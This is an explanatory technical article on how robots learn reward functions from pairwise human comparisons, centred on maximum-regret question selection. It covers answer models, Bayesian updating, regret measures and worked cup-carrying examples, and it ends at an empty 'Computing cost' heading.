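# Choosing questions by maximum regret when a robot learns a reward function from comparisons

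## How a robot learns a reward function from comparisons

In preference-based reward learning, a robot learns what a person wants by showing them two motions at a time and asking which is better. From the answers it estimates a reward function, a formula that scores every possible motion, and it then carries out the motion with the highest score. A person will answer only a limited number of questions, so much of the research concerns which pairs to show. Maximum-regret selection chooses the pair for which acting on a wrong guess about the person's wishes would lose the most reward. Researchers call this loss regret.

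Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) introduced the present form of the method in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* and tested it on a simulated car, then with real people.

### Why ask for comparisons

The direct way to instruct a robot is to write its reward function by hand. The designer then has to put numbers on trade-offs that people normally make without numbers, such as how much slower a robot may go to stay further from someone's chair. Scoring finished motions is not much easier. *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), an article from Stanford's ILIAD robotics lab, gives the example of someone who watches a robot grasp an object and has to rate the grasp from 0 to 10. The rating may be unreliable, and nobody knows how precise it is. According to older psychological research cited in the article, people are fairly reliable when they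 compare a small number of options.

A person can also demonstrate the task by steering the robot or guiding its arm. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains that demonstrations often fall short because remote control is difficult, a robot may have many joints to coordinate, and human attention is limited. Even a skilled demonstration can mislead the robot about what the person wants. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites 2017 driving research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

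Comparisons also take less physical effort than moving a robot's arm by hand. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had twelve people answer comparison questions and rate their workload on a standard questionnaire. Their average rating for physical demand was 3.8, against 31.7 for twelve other people who had moved a robot's arm by hand in an earlier study. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons (17.4 against 24.2), but that difference was not statistically significant.

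However, each answer gives the robot very little information. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so the answer carries on average at most one bit, enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Ten perfect answers can single out one candidate among at most 1,024. The robot learns nothing from an answer it could have predicted.

### Features, weights and the planner

A trajectory is one complete robot motion. The designer describes each trajectory by a few measured properties, called features. For a car these might be its speed, its alignment with the lane and its distance from the nearest other car. Merker and colleagues simulated an arm carrying a cup of coffee and used the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. The reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its features:

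R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The robot knows the features but has to learn the weights, which represent how much the person cares about each feature. Each set of weights is a reward hypothesis, a possible description of what the person wants. Doubling every weight leaves the order of all trajectories unchanged, so most authors limit the length of the weight vector to 1.

The linear form still allows complex rewards, because a feature can be any function of the trajectory, including the output of a neural network. Its main limitation is that the person may care about something that no feature measures.

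The planner is the program that takes a reward hypothesis and returns the trajectory with the highest reward under that hypothesis. It can use any suitable method. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning for a simulated lunar lander, a trajectory optimiser for a robot arm at a table, and value iteration for a delivery robot on a street map. A question, which many papers call a query, is a pair of trajectories that the robot shows to the person.

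**Example**

A robot arm has to carry a cup past a seated person. Each trajectory has two features, speed and distance from the person, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The robot can choose from three trajectories: *direct* (speed 10, distance 1), *middle* (7 and 7) and *wide* (1 and 10). It considers four reward hypotheses.

| Hypothesis (weight on speed, weight on distance) | Reward of direct | Reward of middle | Reward of wide | Planner returns |
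|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (0.9, 0.1) | 9.1 | 7.0 | 1.9 | direct |
| H2 (0.6, 0.4) | 6.4 | 7.0 | 4.6 | middle |
| H3 (0.4, 0.6) | 4.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | middle |
| H4 (0.1, 0.9) | 1.9 | 7.0 | 9.1 | wide |

H2 and H3 disagree about what matters more to the person, yet the planner returns the same trajectory for both.

### How people answer

People don't always pick the trajectory with the higher reward, because they make mistakes, are unsure, or consider things that the features leave out. The robot therefore needs an answer model, which gives the probability that a person with given reward weights picks each trajectory.

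The simpler model assumes that the person picks the better trajectory with a fixed probability p, however similar or different the two trajectories are. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) use this model in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, with p above one half and at most 1. If p = 0.9, one answer in ten is wrong on average.

In the logistic model, which is more common, errors become more frequent as the two rewards approach each other:

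P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

When the two rewards are equal, the person picks A with probability 0.5. The probability is 0.73 when A's reward is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3. In the example, a person who fits H4 picks *middle* over *direct* 99% of the time. A person who fits H2 does so only 65% of the time, because the rewards under H2 are 7.0 for *middle* and 6.4 for *direct*.

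The same question can have very different value under the fixed-accuracy and logistic models. Bıyık and colleagues describe a car learning how fast its passenger likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Under the fixed-accuracy model, asking the passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph looks like an excellent question because it splits the range in half. Under the logistic model, the passenger's answer is close to random, which is surely more realistic.

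Some authors multiply the reward difference by a coefficient, usually written β. A large β describes a careful person, and β = 0 describes one who answers at random. Merker and colleagues give every feature its own β, so that the model can describe a person the robot has told to look at only one feature. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) instead proposes a model that takes confidence into account, because ambiguous comparisons produce unreliable answers.

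The robot's model need not match the person exactly. In simulations by Wilde and colleagues, the robot learned well with the fixed-accuracy model even though the users made more errors when the trajectories were similar. But those errors followed a known rule, which real people's errors may not.

### Updating the posterior

The posterior is the probability of each reward hypothesis after the answers so far. Bayes' rule updates it:

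new probability of a hypothesis ∝ old probability × probability of the answer under that hypothesis

The robot does the multiplication for every hypothesis, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1. The rule treats each answer as independent of the earlier ones once the weights are known.

Suppose that the four hypotheses start with 25% each, and that the robot asks about *direct* and *middle*. The person picks *middle*.

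| Hypothesis | Probability of this answer (logistic) | Posterior, logistic | Posterior, p = 0.9 | Posterior, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.109 | 4.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| H2 | 0.646 | 24.2% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| H3 | 0.917 | 34.4% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| H4 | 0.994 | 37.3% | 32.1% | 33.3% |

Under all three versions, the answer is evidence against H1. Only the logistic model also distinguishes among the other three hypotheses. Under that model, a person who fits H2 might well have chosen *direct*, so the answer favours H4 over H2.

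The column for p = 1, where answers are noiseless, can be read geometrically. Each reward hypothesis is a point in a space with one axis per weight. If the user answers that A is better than B, the weighted sum of the feature differences (A's features minus B's) must be at least zero. The points where the sum is exactly zero form a plane through the origin, or a line if there are only two weights, and the answer eliminates every hypothesis on one side of it. Here *middle* has 3 points less speed than *direct* and 6 points more distance, so *middle* wins whenever the weight on distance is more than half the weight on speed. H1 doesn't meet this condition, so it is eliminated. Each further answer adds another boundary, and Wilde and colleagues call the region that remains the feasible set.

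When answers can be wrong, each answer lowers the weight of the hypotheses on one side of the plane but does not eliminate them, so one mistaken answer cannot rule out the true hypothesis. Under a fixed accuracy of 0.9, the weight of every hypothesis on that side falls by a factor of nine relative to those on the other side. Under the logistic model, the change is gradual, and hypotheses close to the plane hardly change in weight relative to one another.

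Real weights vary continuously, so a program cannot list every hypothesis and works with a finite sample instead. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) used 1,000 weight vectors drawn with a Metropolis algorithm. This algorithm proposes random steps through the weight space and accepts or rejects each one by comparing the posterior at the new point with the posterior at the old one. Over many steps, it visits each region roughly in proportion to the region's probability.

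The starting probabilities matter most when the robot asks few questions. Many authors start with equal probabilities, while others start from demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, when questions are chosen by information gain, collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them afterwards. Their proof assumes that the demonstrations follow the model. Merker and colleagues studied what happens when a person demonstrates some features carelessly. They made the robot discard what it had inferred about those features and learn them from comparisons instead. In simulation, this raised their normalised reward measure by 13.0% after five questions, compared with keeping the flawed starting probabilities.

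### One question at a time

The complete procedure is a loop:

1. Choose a pair of trajectories, using the current posterior.
2. Show the pair to the person and record the answer.
3. Update the posterior.
4. Return to step 1, or stop and give the planner the learned weights.

In their study with people, Tung and colleagues went round this loop six times per task, and Merker and colleagues ten times.

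In step 1 the robot chooses greedily, considering only the next answer. A robot that planned the whole sequence could do better, since a question of little use by itself may make a very good one possible. But finding the best sequence is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Bıyık and Sadigh chose from 500,000 candidate pairs. Looking two questions ahead would mean scoring every possible second pair after each of the two answers to every possible first pair, or 500 billion scores in all. Each additional question multiplies that number by a million.

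Greedy choice has a performance guarantee for volume removal, the 2017 criterion that seeks the question expected to rule out the most weight space. If it may ask about three times as many questions as the best sequence, it removes at least 95% of the volume that sequence removes. Bıyık and colleagues caution that this guarantee concerns the volume removed and is little evidence of how well the robot learns. No such guarantee exists for information gain.

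Computing time was the more pressing problem in the early work. In the five simulated tasks that Stanford ILIAD reported, finding one question took between 79 and 189 seconds on average, far too long for someone waiting to answer. Bıyık and Sadigh cut this to about four to six seconds per question by generating ten questions at once. The robot then needs more questions in total, because it cannot use the answers to earlier questions in a batch to choose the later ones.

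The loop has changed little since 2017, and most of the new ideas concern step 1. Information gain, which selects the question whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights most, followed volume removal, and maximum regret appeared in 2020. In *APReL*, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) collected five criteria in one software library and noted that regret and Thompson sampling need fewer answers when the aim is to find the best trajectory rather than to learn the reward function itself. In 2026 Merker and colleagues and Tung and colleagues still use linear rewards, logistic answers and a sampled posterior, and both choose questions by information gain. Tung and colleagues also let the robot alter the simulated scene, for example by moving objects on the table, so that the two trajectories differ more clearly. Comparisons do not always need a person. For its tests on real robot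 data, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) pairs a successful attempt at a task with a failed one and labels the success as better.

Suppose the arm with the cup asks a second question, *middle* against *wide*, and the person again picks *middle*. Under the logistic model, H2 and H3 now have a probability of 42.3% each, and H1 and H4 have 7.7% each. Showing *direct* against *wide* would separate H2 from H3 well, because a person who fits H2 picks *direct* 86% of the time and a person who fits H3 picks *wide* just as often. But the arm would take the middle trajectory under either hypothesis. Comparing *direct* with *middle* again would give less information about the weights overall, but it would test H1, which is unlikely and calls for a different motion. Which pair the robot should show next depends on whether it has to learn the weights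 or only the best trajectory.

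## Regret between two reward hypotheses

A person whose robot arm carries their cup sees the arm's motion but not the reward weights. In the earlier example, H2 and H3 lead to the same motion, so the person has no reason to care which one the robot has learned. Regret measures the difference between two hypotheses by how much the person loses when the robot plans with the wrong one.

### Different weights, same trajectory

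We use the cup task again, with new numbers. The features are speed and clearance (the distance from the person), and the planner can choose from three trajectories: T1 (speed 10, clearance 0), T2 (speed 7, clearance 6) and T3 (speed 0, clearance 10).

**Example**

| Hypothesis (weight on speed, weight on clearance) | Reward of T1 | Reward of T2 | Reward of T3 | Planner returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
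| A (0.9, 0.1) | 9.0 | 6.9 | 1.0 | T1 |
| B (0.7, 0.3) | 7.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 | T1 |
| C (0.4, 0.6) | 4.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | T2 |
| D (0.1, 0.9) | 1.0 | 6.1 | 9.0 | T3 |

A person who fits A cares nine times as much about speed as about clearance, and a person who fits B cares a little over twice as much. The planner returns T1 for both, as it does for every hypothesis that puts more than two thirds of the weight on speed. It returns T2 when the weight on speed is between about 0.36 and 0.67, and T3 when it is lower. The infinitely many possible weights therefore lead to only three outcomes. In earlier work, Wilde and colleagues called a set of weights that lead to the same outcome an equivalence region.

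This is hardly surprising with only three trajectories, but something similar seems to happen with a car that can steer and accelerate by any amount, which might be expected to respond to every small change in the weights. Wilde and colleagues tested this in 2020 on a simulated car that shares the road with another vehicle. They drew 3,000 sets of weights at random and calculated two errors for each. The weight error depends on the angle between the random weights and the user's true weights. The trajectory error is the extra cost of the resulting drive, judged by the user's weights, as a fraction of the lowest possible cost. The weight errors were spread evenly over their range, but the trajectory errors clustered at a few values, almost as if the car had only a few drives available.

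The planner may have caused some of that clustering. In their learning experiments with the same car, Wilde and colleagues compared each trajectory from their numerical solver with a stored set and kept the best. If they also did this for the 3,000 weights, the stored set would have favoured a limited number of outcomes.

We can also expect clusters without any stored set. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to pass an obstacle. Over a range of weights, the best trajectory is the tightest one that still makes the detour. The planner switches to the other side of the obstacle only when the weight on a short route becomes high enough.

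At such a switch, a very small change in the weights can greatly reduce the person's reward. Suppose D is true. If the robot's estimate puts a weight of 0.37 on speed, the planner returns T2 and the person loses 2.9 points of reward. At 0.36, it returns T3 and the person loses nothing. Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved more generally that there is no upper limit on the reward the person can lose, however small the angle between the learned and true weights, as long as it isn't zero.

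### Calculating regret

To calculate the regret of planning for one hypothesis when another is true, take the best trajectory for each and score both with the true weights:

regret = true reward of the best trajectory − true reward of the trajectory the robot planned

The wrong hypothesis only determines which trajectory the robot carries out. It plays no part in the scoring.

**Example**

| Trajectory | Loss if A is true | Loss if B is true | Loss if C is true | Loss if D is true |
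|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 8 |
| T2 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.9 |
| T3 | 8 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the robot plans for A when C is true, it carries out A's trajectory, T1, and its regret is 2.4, the value for T1 in the column for C. If it plans for C when A is true, it carries out T2 and its regret is 2.1. A and B have different weights, but planning for either one when the other is true gives zero regret, so a question that separates them cannot improve what the robot does in this task.

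The two directions can differ widely. If the robot plans for C and the person fits B, the loss is 0.3. If it plans for B and the person fits C, the loss is 2.4.

### Three published forms

Researchers have defined regret as a cost ratio, as one minus a reward ratio and as a reward difference.

| Form | Formula, scored with the true weights | Value when nothing is lost | Unreliable when |
|---|---|---|---|
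| Cost ratio | cost of planned trajectory ÷ lowest cost | 1 | the lowest cost is near zero or negative |
| One minus reward ratio | 1 − (reward of planned trajectory ÷ highest reward) | 0 | the highest reward is near zero or negative |
| Reward difference | highest reward − reward of planned trajectory | 0 | hypotheses have weights on different scales |

Wilde and colleagues defined regret as a cost ratio because their general model gives each trajectory a cost that the robot minimises. A value of 1.2 means that the planned trajectory has a cost 20% higher than the best one. For their car experiments, which used rewards, they changed to one minus the ratio. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses the reward difference, as in the table of losses above.

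A regret ratio divides by the best achievable value, so it becomes unreliable when that value is near zero. For example, a delivery robot might incur a cost only when it enters areas its user has marked. If it can avoid them all, the lowest cost is zero and the ratio is undefined. If the lowest cost is 0.01, a trajectory with a cost of 0.03 has a ratio of 3, although the user would barely notice the difference.

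**Negative rewards.** Rewards are often negative, for example when every feature is something to avoid. In one of Wilde and Alonso-Mora's examples, the best trajectory has a reward of −5.84 and a worse one has −6.36. The reward ratio is then 1.09, and one minus the ratio is −0.09, so the worse trajectory appears to have less regret than the best one. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that the ratio has to be inverted in this case, which gives a loss of 0.08. Tasks with both positive and negative rewards need some normalisation.

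Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change anyone's preferences. In the cup example, planning for C when A is true loses 2.1 points both before and after the shift, but one minus the reward ratio falls from 0.23 to 0.11.

The reward difference has the opposite weakness, because it depends on how the designer fixes the overall size of the weights. Doubling all the weights doubles the regret. In the cup example, the two weights of each hypothesis sum to 1, and T1 loses less under C (2.4) than T2 loses under D (2.9). If each weight vector has length 1 instead, the losses become 3.3 and 3.2, and the order reverses. One minus the reward ratio is 0.38 and 0.32 under either convention.

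The difference does have a practical advantage. For a fixed trajectory, it is a convex function of the true weights, so the largest loss over a region bounded by planes always occurs at a corner of the region. In the cup example, T2 loses most at the extremes, A and D. If the region has few corners, a program can find the largest loss by checking them all.

Shifting or scaling the rewards does not change normalised regret. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as the gap to the best value divided by the gap between the best and worst values. The result lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't measure the size of the loss. T1 is the worst trajectory under both C and D, so its normalised regret is 1 under both, although the person loses 2.4 points under one and 8 under the other.

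The same paper objects to every measure that starts from the best case, because none distinguishes beneficial from harmful performance. In the cup example, a regret of 3 could mean that the coffee arrives a little late or that it spills on someone's lap, depending on how well the best trajectory would have done.

### Units of the features

Regret also depends on the units the designer uses for each feature. Wilson, in *On the Variation of Max Regret* (2023), shows this with a choice between two versions of a product, each described by its gain in reputation and its profit in euros. Version α scores (20, 2) and version β scores (44, 1). The user's weights are unknown, but the user has already said that α is at least as good as a third version, which scores (24, 1). If the weights sum to 1, the user can lose at most 4 by choosing α and at most 1 by choosing β, so β looks safer.

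Wilson then changes euros into cents and keeps the rule that the weights sum to 1. The largest loss is now about 19 for α and 100 for β, so α looks safer. The products and the user's answer haven't changed, but the rule now gives each set of weights a different size, as happened when the rule in the cup example changed from sum 1 to length 1.

A robot designer who measures speed in metres per second and clearance in centimetres faces the same problem. Common remedies are to divide each feature by its range or its standard deviation. Wilson points out that both depend on which alternatives the designer includes, and that adding one very poor alternative can change the scale considerably. A single absurd sampled trajectory, such as one where the arm swings far from the table, could reduce the influence of clearance on every later question, so it is worth checking whether the largest regrets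 stay in the same order under another reasonable scaling.

### Regret depends on the task

A regret of zero between two hypotheses applies only to the task in which the robot calculated it. Suppose the designer limits the arm's speed to 9, so that T1 becomes (9, 0). T1 is still the best trajectory under A, with 8.1 points against 6.9 for T2, but under B it scores 6.3 and T2 scores 6.7. The best trajectory now depends on which hypothesis is true, so a robot that stopped distinguishing between A and B before the change may choose the wrong trajectory.

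Wilde and Alonso-Mora found the same effect with a simulated vehicle that could choose how tightly to turn. The user cared equally about a short path and a smooth one (weights 0.5 and 0.5). Two estimates of these weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), were equally far from the truth. For one goal, planning with the first estimate lost 0.08 points of reward and planning with the second lost 0.52. For another goal, the first lost 0.17 and the second lost nothing.

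If the robot will do many tasks with the same reward function, the designer can calculate regret over several representative scenes, though this requires more planning computation. Otherwise, it may be better to choose questions to learn the reward weights accurately.

Computing regret requires the best trajectory for every reward hypothesis. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) considers environments with long tasks and continuous states, where finding the optimal behaviour for even one reward function is intractable. It instead judges a learned reward function by how closely its ranking of a large set of trajectories matches the true ranking. This is a reasonable substitute for regret where no planner can find the best trajectories, though it also counts mistakes among trajectories that the robot would never choose.

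### Symmetric regret

Before the person answers, the robot does not know which of two hypotheses is closer to the truth. Wilde and colleagues therefore add the regret in both directions and call the sum symmetric regret. The symmetric regret is 2.4 + 2.1 = 4.5 for A and C, 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7 for B and C, and 0 for A and B.

With reward differences, the sum simplifies to one product:

symmetric regret = (weights of H − weights of H′) · (features of H's best trajectory − features of H′'s best trajectory)

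The dot means that the robot multiplies the two differences feature by feature and adds the results. For A and D, the weights differ by (0.8, −0.8) and the trajectories by (10, −10), so the symmetric regret is 8 + 8 = 16. Two hypotheses have a large symmetric regret only if they differ in both weights and behaviour. If the planner returns the same trajectory for both, the symmetric regret is zero however far apart the weights are.

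The choice between the published forms also matters when the robot selects a question, because the robot multiplies symmetric regret by the probabilities of the two hypotheses. With cost ratios, two hypotheses that share an optimal trajectory have a symmetric regret of 1 + 1 = 2, not 0. If each has a probability of 40%, their score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.32. Suppose another pair has probabilities of 40% and 10%, and optimizing for either hypothesis when the other is true would double the person's cost. That pair's score is only 0.4 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.16, so a robot using this formula as written would choose the first pair and show the person two identical trajectories. Subtracting 1 from each ratio fixes this by changing the scores to 0 and 0.08.

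### Earlier uses of regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax-regret rule in the 1950s for decisions under uncertainty. The rule selects the option whose largest regret over all the possibilities is smallest. In the cup example, the largest regret is 8 for T1, 2.9 for T2 and 8 for T3, so the rule selects T2.

Savage did not fully endorse the rule, and it has a known defect. Adding an option that the rule does not select can change its choice between the others. Suppose P earns 5 points under one hypothesis and 3 under another, while Q earns 3 and 6. The largest regret is 3 for P and 2 for Q, so the rule selects Q. If we add S, which earns 9 and 0, the largest regrets become 4 for P, 6 for Q and 6 for S, so the rule selects P.

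Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, accept that the rule has such difficulties but use it for a different purpose. Their regret measures how much a user could lose because a computer system does not know the user's preferences, rather than an emotion of the decision maker. In their small example configuration problem, the system knows only upper and lower bounds on how much the user values each part. The rule selects the one of five possible configurations with which the user could lose at most 7 points. The maximum loss with each of the other four is between 10 and 18 points.

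Critics of minimax regret argue that a system should assign probabilities to the possible preferences and maximise the expected result. Boutilier and colleagues reply that reasonable probabilities are often hard to obtain, and that a good average doesn't help a user whose own result is poor. In procurement, for example, they note that clients want a guarantee on how much savings they might miss. Maximum-regret selection in robotics uses part of each approach, since it looks for the largest loss but weights it by the posterior.

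Researchers were also using regret to choose questions well before 2020. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003), Wang and Boutilier chose questions by how much the answers would reduce minimax regret. Users would say whether they preferred a guaranteed outcome to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. In 2006, Boutilier and colleagues compared reducing uncertainty evenly over all possible preferences with concentrating on the preferences relevant to the decision. The second method worked much better in practice, although the first had the stronger theoretical guarantee.

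*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extended the approach to sequences of actions with uncertain results. It describes a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. The policy's value is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward. If the frequencies are treated as features and the rewards as weights, the paper's regret is the reward difference used for robots. Its questions asked whether the reward for one action in one state was above a certain value, but it listed comparisons between trajectories as a possible alternative.

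They preferred regret to the maximin rule, which selects the policy with the best worst-case reward and tends to be overcautious. Maximin can give a policy a low score because of a reward function under which every policy does badly, whereas regret penalizes a policy only if another would have done better under the same reward function.

Wilde and colleagues took the idea from robust shortest-path problems, where a planner must choose a route knowing only a range for the cost of each road. Montemanni and Gambardella (2005), in *The robust shortest path problem with interval data via Benders decomposition*, describe a robust path as one that is not too far from the shortest path, whatever the actual costs are.

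Suppose a motorway takes between 30 and 60 minutes and a back road takes between 40 and 45. A driver who takes the motorway may lose up to 20 minutes compared with the better choice, and one who takes the back road may lose up to 15 minutes, so the back road is the robust route. The driver has to accept the uncertainty about traffic, but a robot that is uncertain about a person's reward weights can reduce that uncertainty by asking the person questions.

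## Finding the next question step by step

Symmetric regret measures the difference between two given hypotheses. To choose a question, the robot searches all the hypotheses still possible and finds the two with the largest symmetric regret. It then shows the person the best trajectory for each. Wilde and colleagues first formulated this search for a person who never makes a mistake, then adapted it for people who do.

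### The search when every answer is correct

If the person always picks the trajectory with the higher reward, each answer narrows the feasible set. The robot looks within that set for the two hypotheses, H and H′, that solve this problem:

maximise the symmetric regret of H and H′

subject to two conditions:

- H and H′ both agree with every answer so far
- every weight in H and H′ lies between the lower and upper limits that the designer has set.

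**Example**

In the cup task, let the weight on speed be any number s from 0 to 1, and the weight on clearance be 1 − s. Before the first answer, the two hypotheses with the largest symmetric regret, 20, are s = 1 (only speed matters) and s = 0 (only clearance matters), so the robot asks the person to choose between T1 and T3.

If the person picks T3, s can be at most 0.5. The largest symmetric regret is then 5.5, between s = 0 and s = 0.5, and the next question is T2 against T3. If the person picks T1, s must be at least 0.5. The largest symmetric regret is then 4.5, and the next question is T1 against T2.

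### Why the exact search is hard

With one unknown weight, the answer is easy to find by hand. The problem becomes difficult with more weights because the robot has to multiply unknown weights by unknown features. These are the features of the best trajectory for H, and the robot doesn't know that trajectory until it has chosen H. This kind of problem is called a bilinear program.

The problem is also non-convex, so a solver can stop at a peak when a higher one exists elsewhere. Suppose we fix H′ at s = 0.5, where the planner returns T2, and look for the best partner H. With H at s = 0, the symmetric regret is 5.5. It falls to 1.5 as s approaches 0.36, then drops to zero because the planner returns T2 for both hypotheses. At about 0.67 it jumps back to 1.5, and it rises to 4.5 at s = 1. A solver that starts at 0.8 and always moves uphill will end at s = 1 and miss the better partner at s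 = 0. The regret is flat around 0.6, so a solver that starts there has no uphill direction to follow.

The shortcut from the previous section, checking only the corners of the region, doesn't help much here. It works for the loss of one fixed trajectory, but symmetric regret jumps wherever the planner switches trajectories, so the robot would have to know the boundaries of every equivalence region. The number of corners also grows very quickly with the number of weights. With 19 weights, as in one of the 2020 experiments, the limits on the weights alone produce 2¹⁹ corners, or 524,288.

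Wilde's doctoral thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (2020), examines both difficulties for robots that plan on a graph, a network of junctions and connections. Describing one such region exactly can require as many boundary planes as there are alternative routes from start to goal. Finding the hypothesis under which a given route has the largest regret is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

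The second result depends on the constraints. Without them, the robot could give every connection on the route its highest possible cost and every other connection its lowest. Constraints link these costs, so the robot can't set each one separately. To prove that this makes the problem hard, Wilde used the subset-sum problem, which involves choosing numbers from a list so that their total is as close as possible to a limit without exceeding it. In his graph, the route can make a detour for each number, and a constraint on the weights takes the place of the limit. A fast exact method for finding the maximum regret would therefore also solve subset-sum.

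The proof allows any linear constraints on the weights, but a person's answers produce only constraints that compare two routes. Wilde does not treat this narrower case separately, so a particular set of answers may be much easier to handle than the general result suggests.

### The practical algorithm

Wilde and colleagues avoid the exact search by working with a finite list of hypotheses. The robot does the first three steps once, before it asks anything:

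1. Draw a set of hypotheses at random, uniformly between the limits on each weight.
2. Run the planner for each hypothesis and store the trajectory with its features.
3. Score every stored trajectory under every hypothesis, and enter the regrets in a table.

It then repeats the next three steps for each question:

4. Calculate a score for every pair of hypotheses: probability of H × probability of H′ × symmetric regret.
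5. Show the person the two trajectories that belong to the pair with the highest score.
6. Update the posterior with the answer.

In step 6, the robot uses Bayes' rule with the fixed-accuracy answer model. After a fixed number of questions, it plans for the average of the weights. The next section discusses other choices.

The two probabilities in step 4 replace the rule that both hypotheses must agree with all the answers. If the robot used only symmetric regret, it would show the same pair of trajectories forever, because an answer that may be wrong can't rule out any hypothesis. Because the score multiplies the two probabilities, the robot chooses a pair of hypotheses with an unlikely member only if the pair's symmetric regret is very large.

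Bıyık and colleagues describe a criterion with a similar structure, called disagreement, in their 2021 software library. It also chooses two sets of weights first and then uses a planner to find the trajectories. The two sets must both be likely and differ strongly from each other. For both criteria, the library picks trajectories from a set stored beforehand.

### Settings in the published tests

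**Number of hypotheses.** In their 2020 driving tests, Wilde and colleagues sampled 200 sets of weights and planned a trajectory for each, which gave them 40,000 pairs. Only 19,900 of these are different, because the larger figure counts each pair in both orders and includes pairs of a hypothesis with itself. Their 2021 driving simulation also used 200 trajectories, and they made sure that all were different.

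The robot can only ask about trajectories on its list. If a trajectory is best for 1% of the weight space, a random sample of 200 hypotheses will miss it 13% of the time. More hypotheses reduce this risk, but each one requires another run of the planner, and doubling the number of hypotheses quadruples the number of pairs.

Some tasks need far fewer trajectories. In a 2020 experiment, a mobile robot that travelled between fixed points stored only 5 to 32 trajectories for each pair of start and goal, even though it had 19 weights to learn. Its planner worked on a grid of possible states, which limited how many different trajectories it could return.

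**Assumed accuracy.** The 2020 tests used p = 0.85, so the robot assumed about one answer in seven was wrong. With a lower p, unlikely hypotheses keep more of their probability after each answer, so the robot is more likely to ask about them again.

Wilde's thesis tested what happens when the assumed accuracy is wrong, but with questions chosen to rule out as many equivalence regions as possible rather than by maximum regret. The simulated people had an accuracy of 0.7 or 0.85, and the robot's estimate was correct, 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The error made very little difference. The true accuracy mattered more, especially when there were many constraints to learn. At 0.7, the robot made little progress in 20 questions. Each combination had only 20 trials, and maximum-regret selection may not be equally tolerant of a wrong estimate.

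### Three questions about the cup

**Example**

The robot starts with the four hypotheses from the previous section, each with a probability of 25%, and assumes an accuracy of 0.85. The table shows the score of each pair before each question. The person picks T3 in the first question and T2 in the second.

| Pair | Trajectories | Symmetric regret | Score, question 1 | Score, question 2 | Score, question 3 |
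|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | T1, T3 | 16 | **1.00** | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| B and D | T1, T3 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| A and C | T1, T2 | 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | **0.34** |
| C and D | T2, T3 | 3.3 | 0.21 | **0.60** | 0.25 |
| B and C | T1, T2 | 2.7 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| A and B | T1, T1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Question 1.** All the hypotheses are equally likely, so the pair with the largest symmetric regret has the highest score. That pair is A and D, with a score of 0.25 × 0.25 × 16 = 1.00, so the robot shows T1 and T3.

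The person picks T3. C and D agree with this answer, while A and B do not. The robot multiplies 0.25 by 0.85 for C and D and by 0.15 for A and B, then rescales. The posterior is now 0.075 each for A and B, and 0.425 each for C and D.

**Question 2.** A and D still have the largest symmetric regret, but A has become unlikely, so their score is only 0.075 × 0.425 × 16 = 0.51. The score for C and D is 0.425 × 0.425 × 3.3 = 0.60, so the robot shows T2 and T3.

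The person picks T2 over T3. Only D gives T3 the higher reward. The posterior is 0.115 each for A, B and D, and 0.654 for C. A and B are slightly more likely than before, because someone who cares mostly about speed would also prefer T2 to T3.

**Question 3.** The best pair is now A and C, with a score of 0.34, and the robot shows T1 and T2. If the person picks T2 again, the probability of C rises to 81%.

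If the person had picked T1 in the first question, the robot would have asked the same question again, a problem discussed in a later section.

A slightly lower assumed accuracy would have changed the second question. With p = 0.8, the posterior after the first answer is 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The pair A and D then scores 0.64 and the pair C and D scores 0.53, so the robot would show T1 and T3 again. The switch happens at an accuracy of about 0.83. Under the logistic model, the choice is clear. A person who fits A would almost never pick T3 over T1, so the first answer nearly eliminates A, and C and D score 0.81 against 0.06 for A and D.

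The result also depends on scoring hypotheses one pair at a time. A and B both lead to T1, so two pairs lead to the question T1 against T3. If the robot added up the scores of all pairs that lead to the same question, T1 against T3 would score 0.89 before the second question, and T2 against T3 would still score 0.60. A designer who wants to use the probability that each trajectory is best, rather than the probability of single hypotheses, would therefore get a different question.

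### Computing cost

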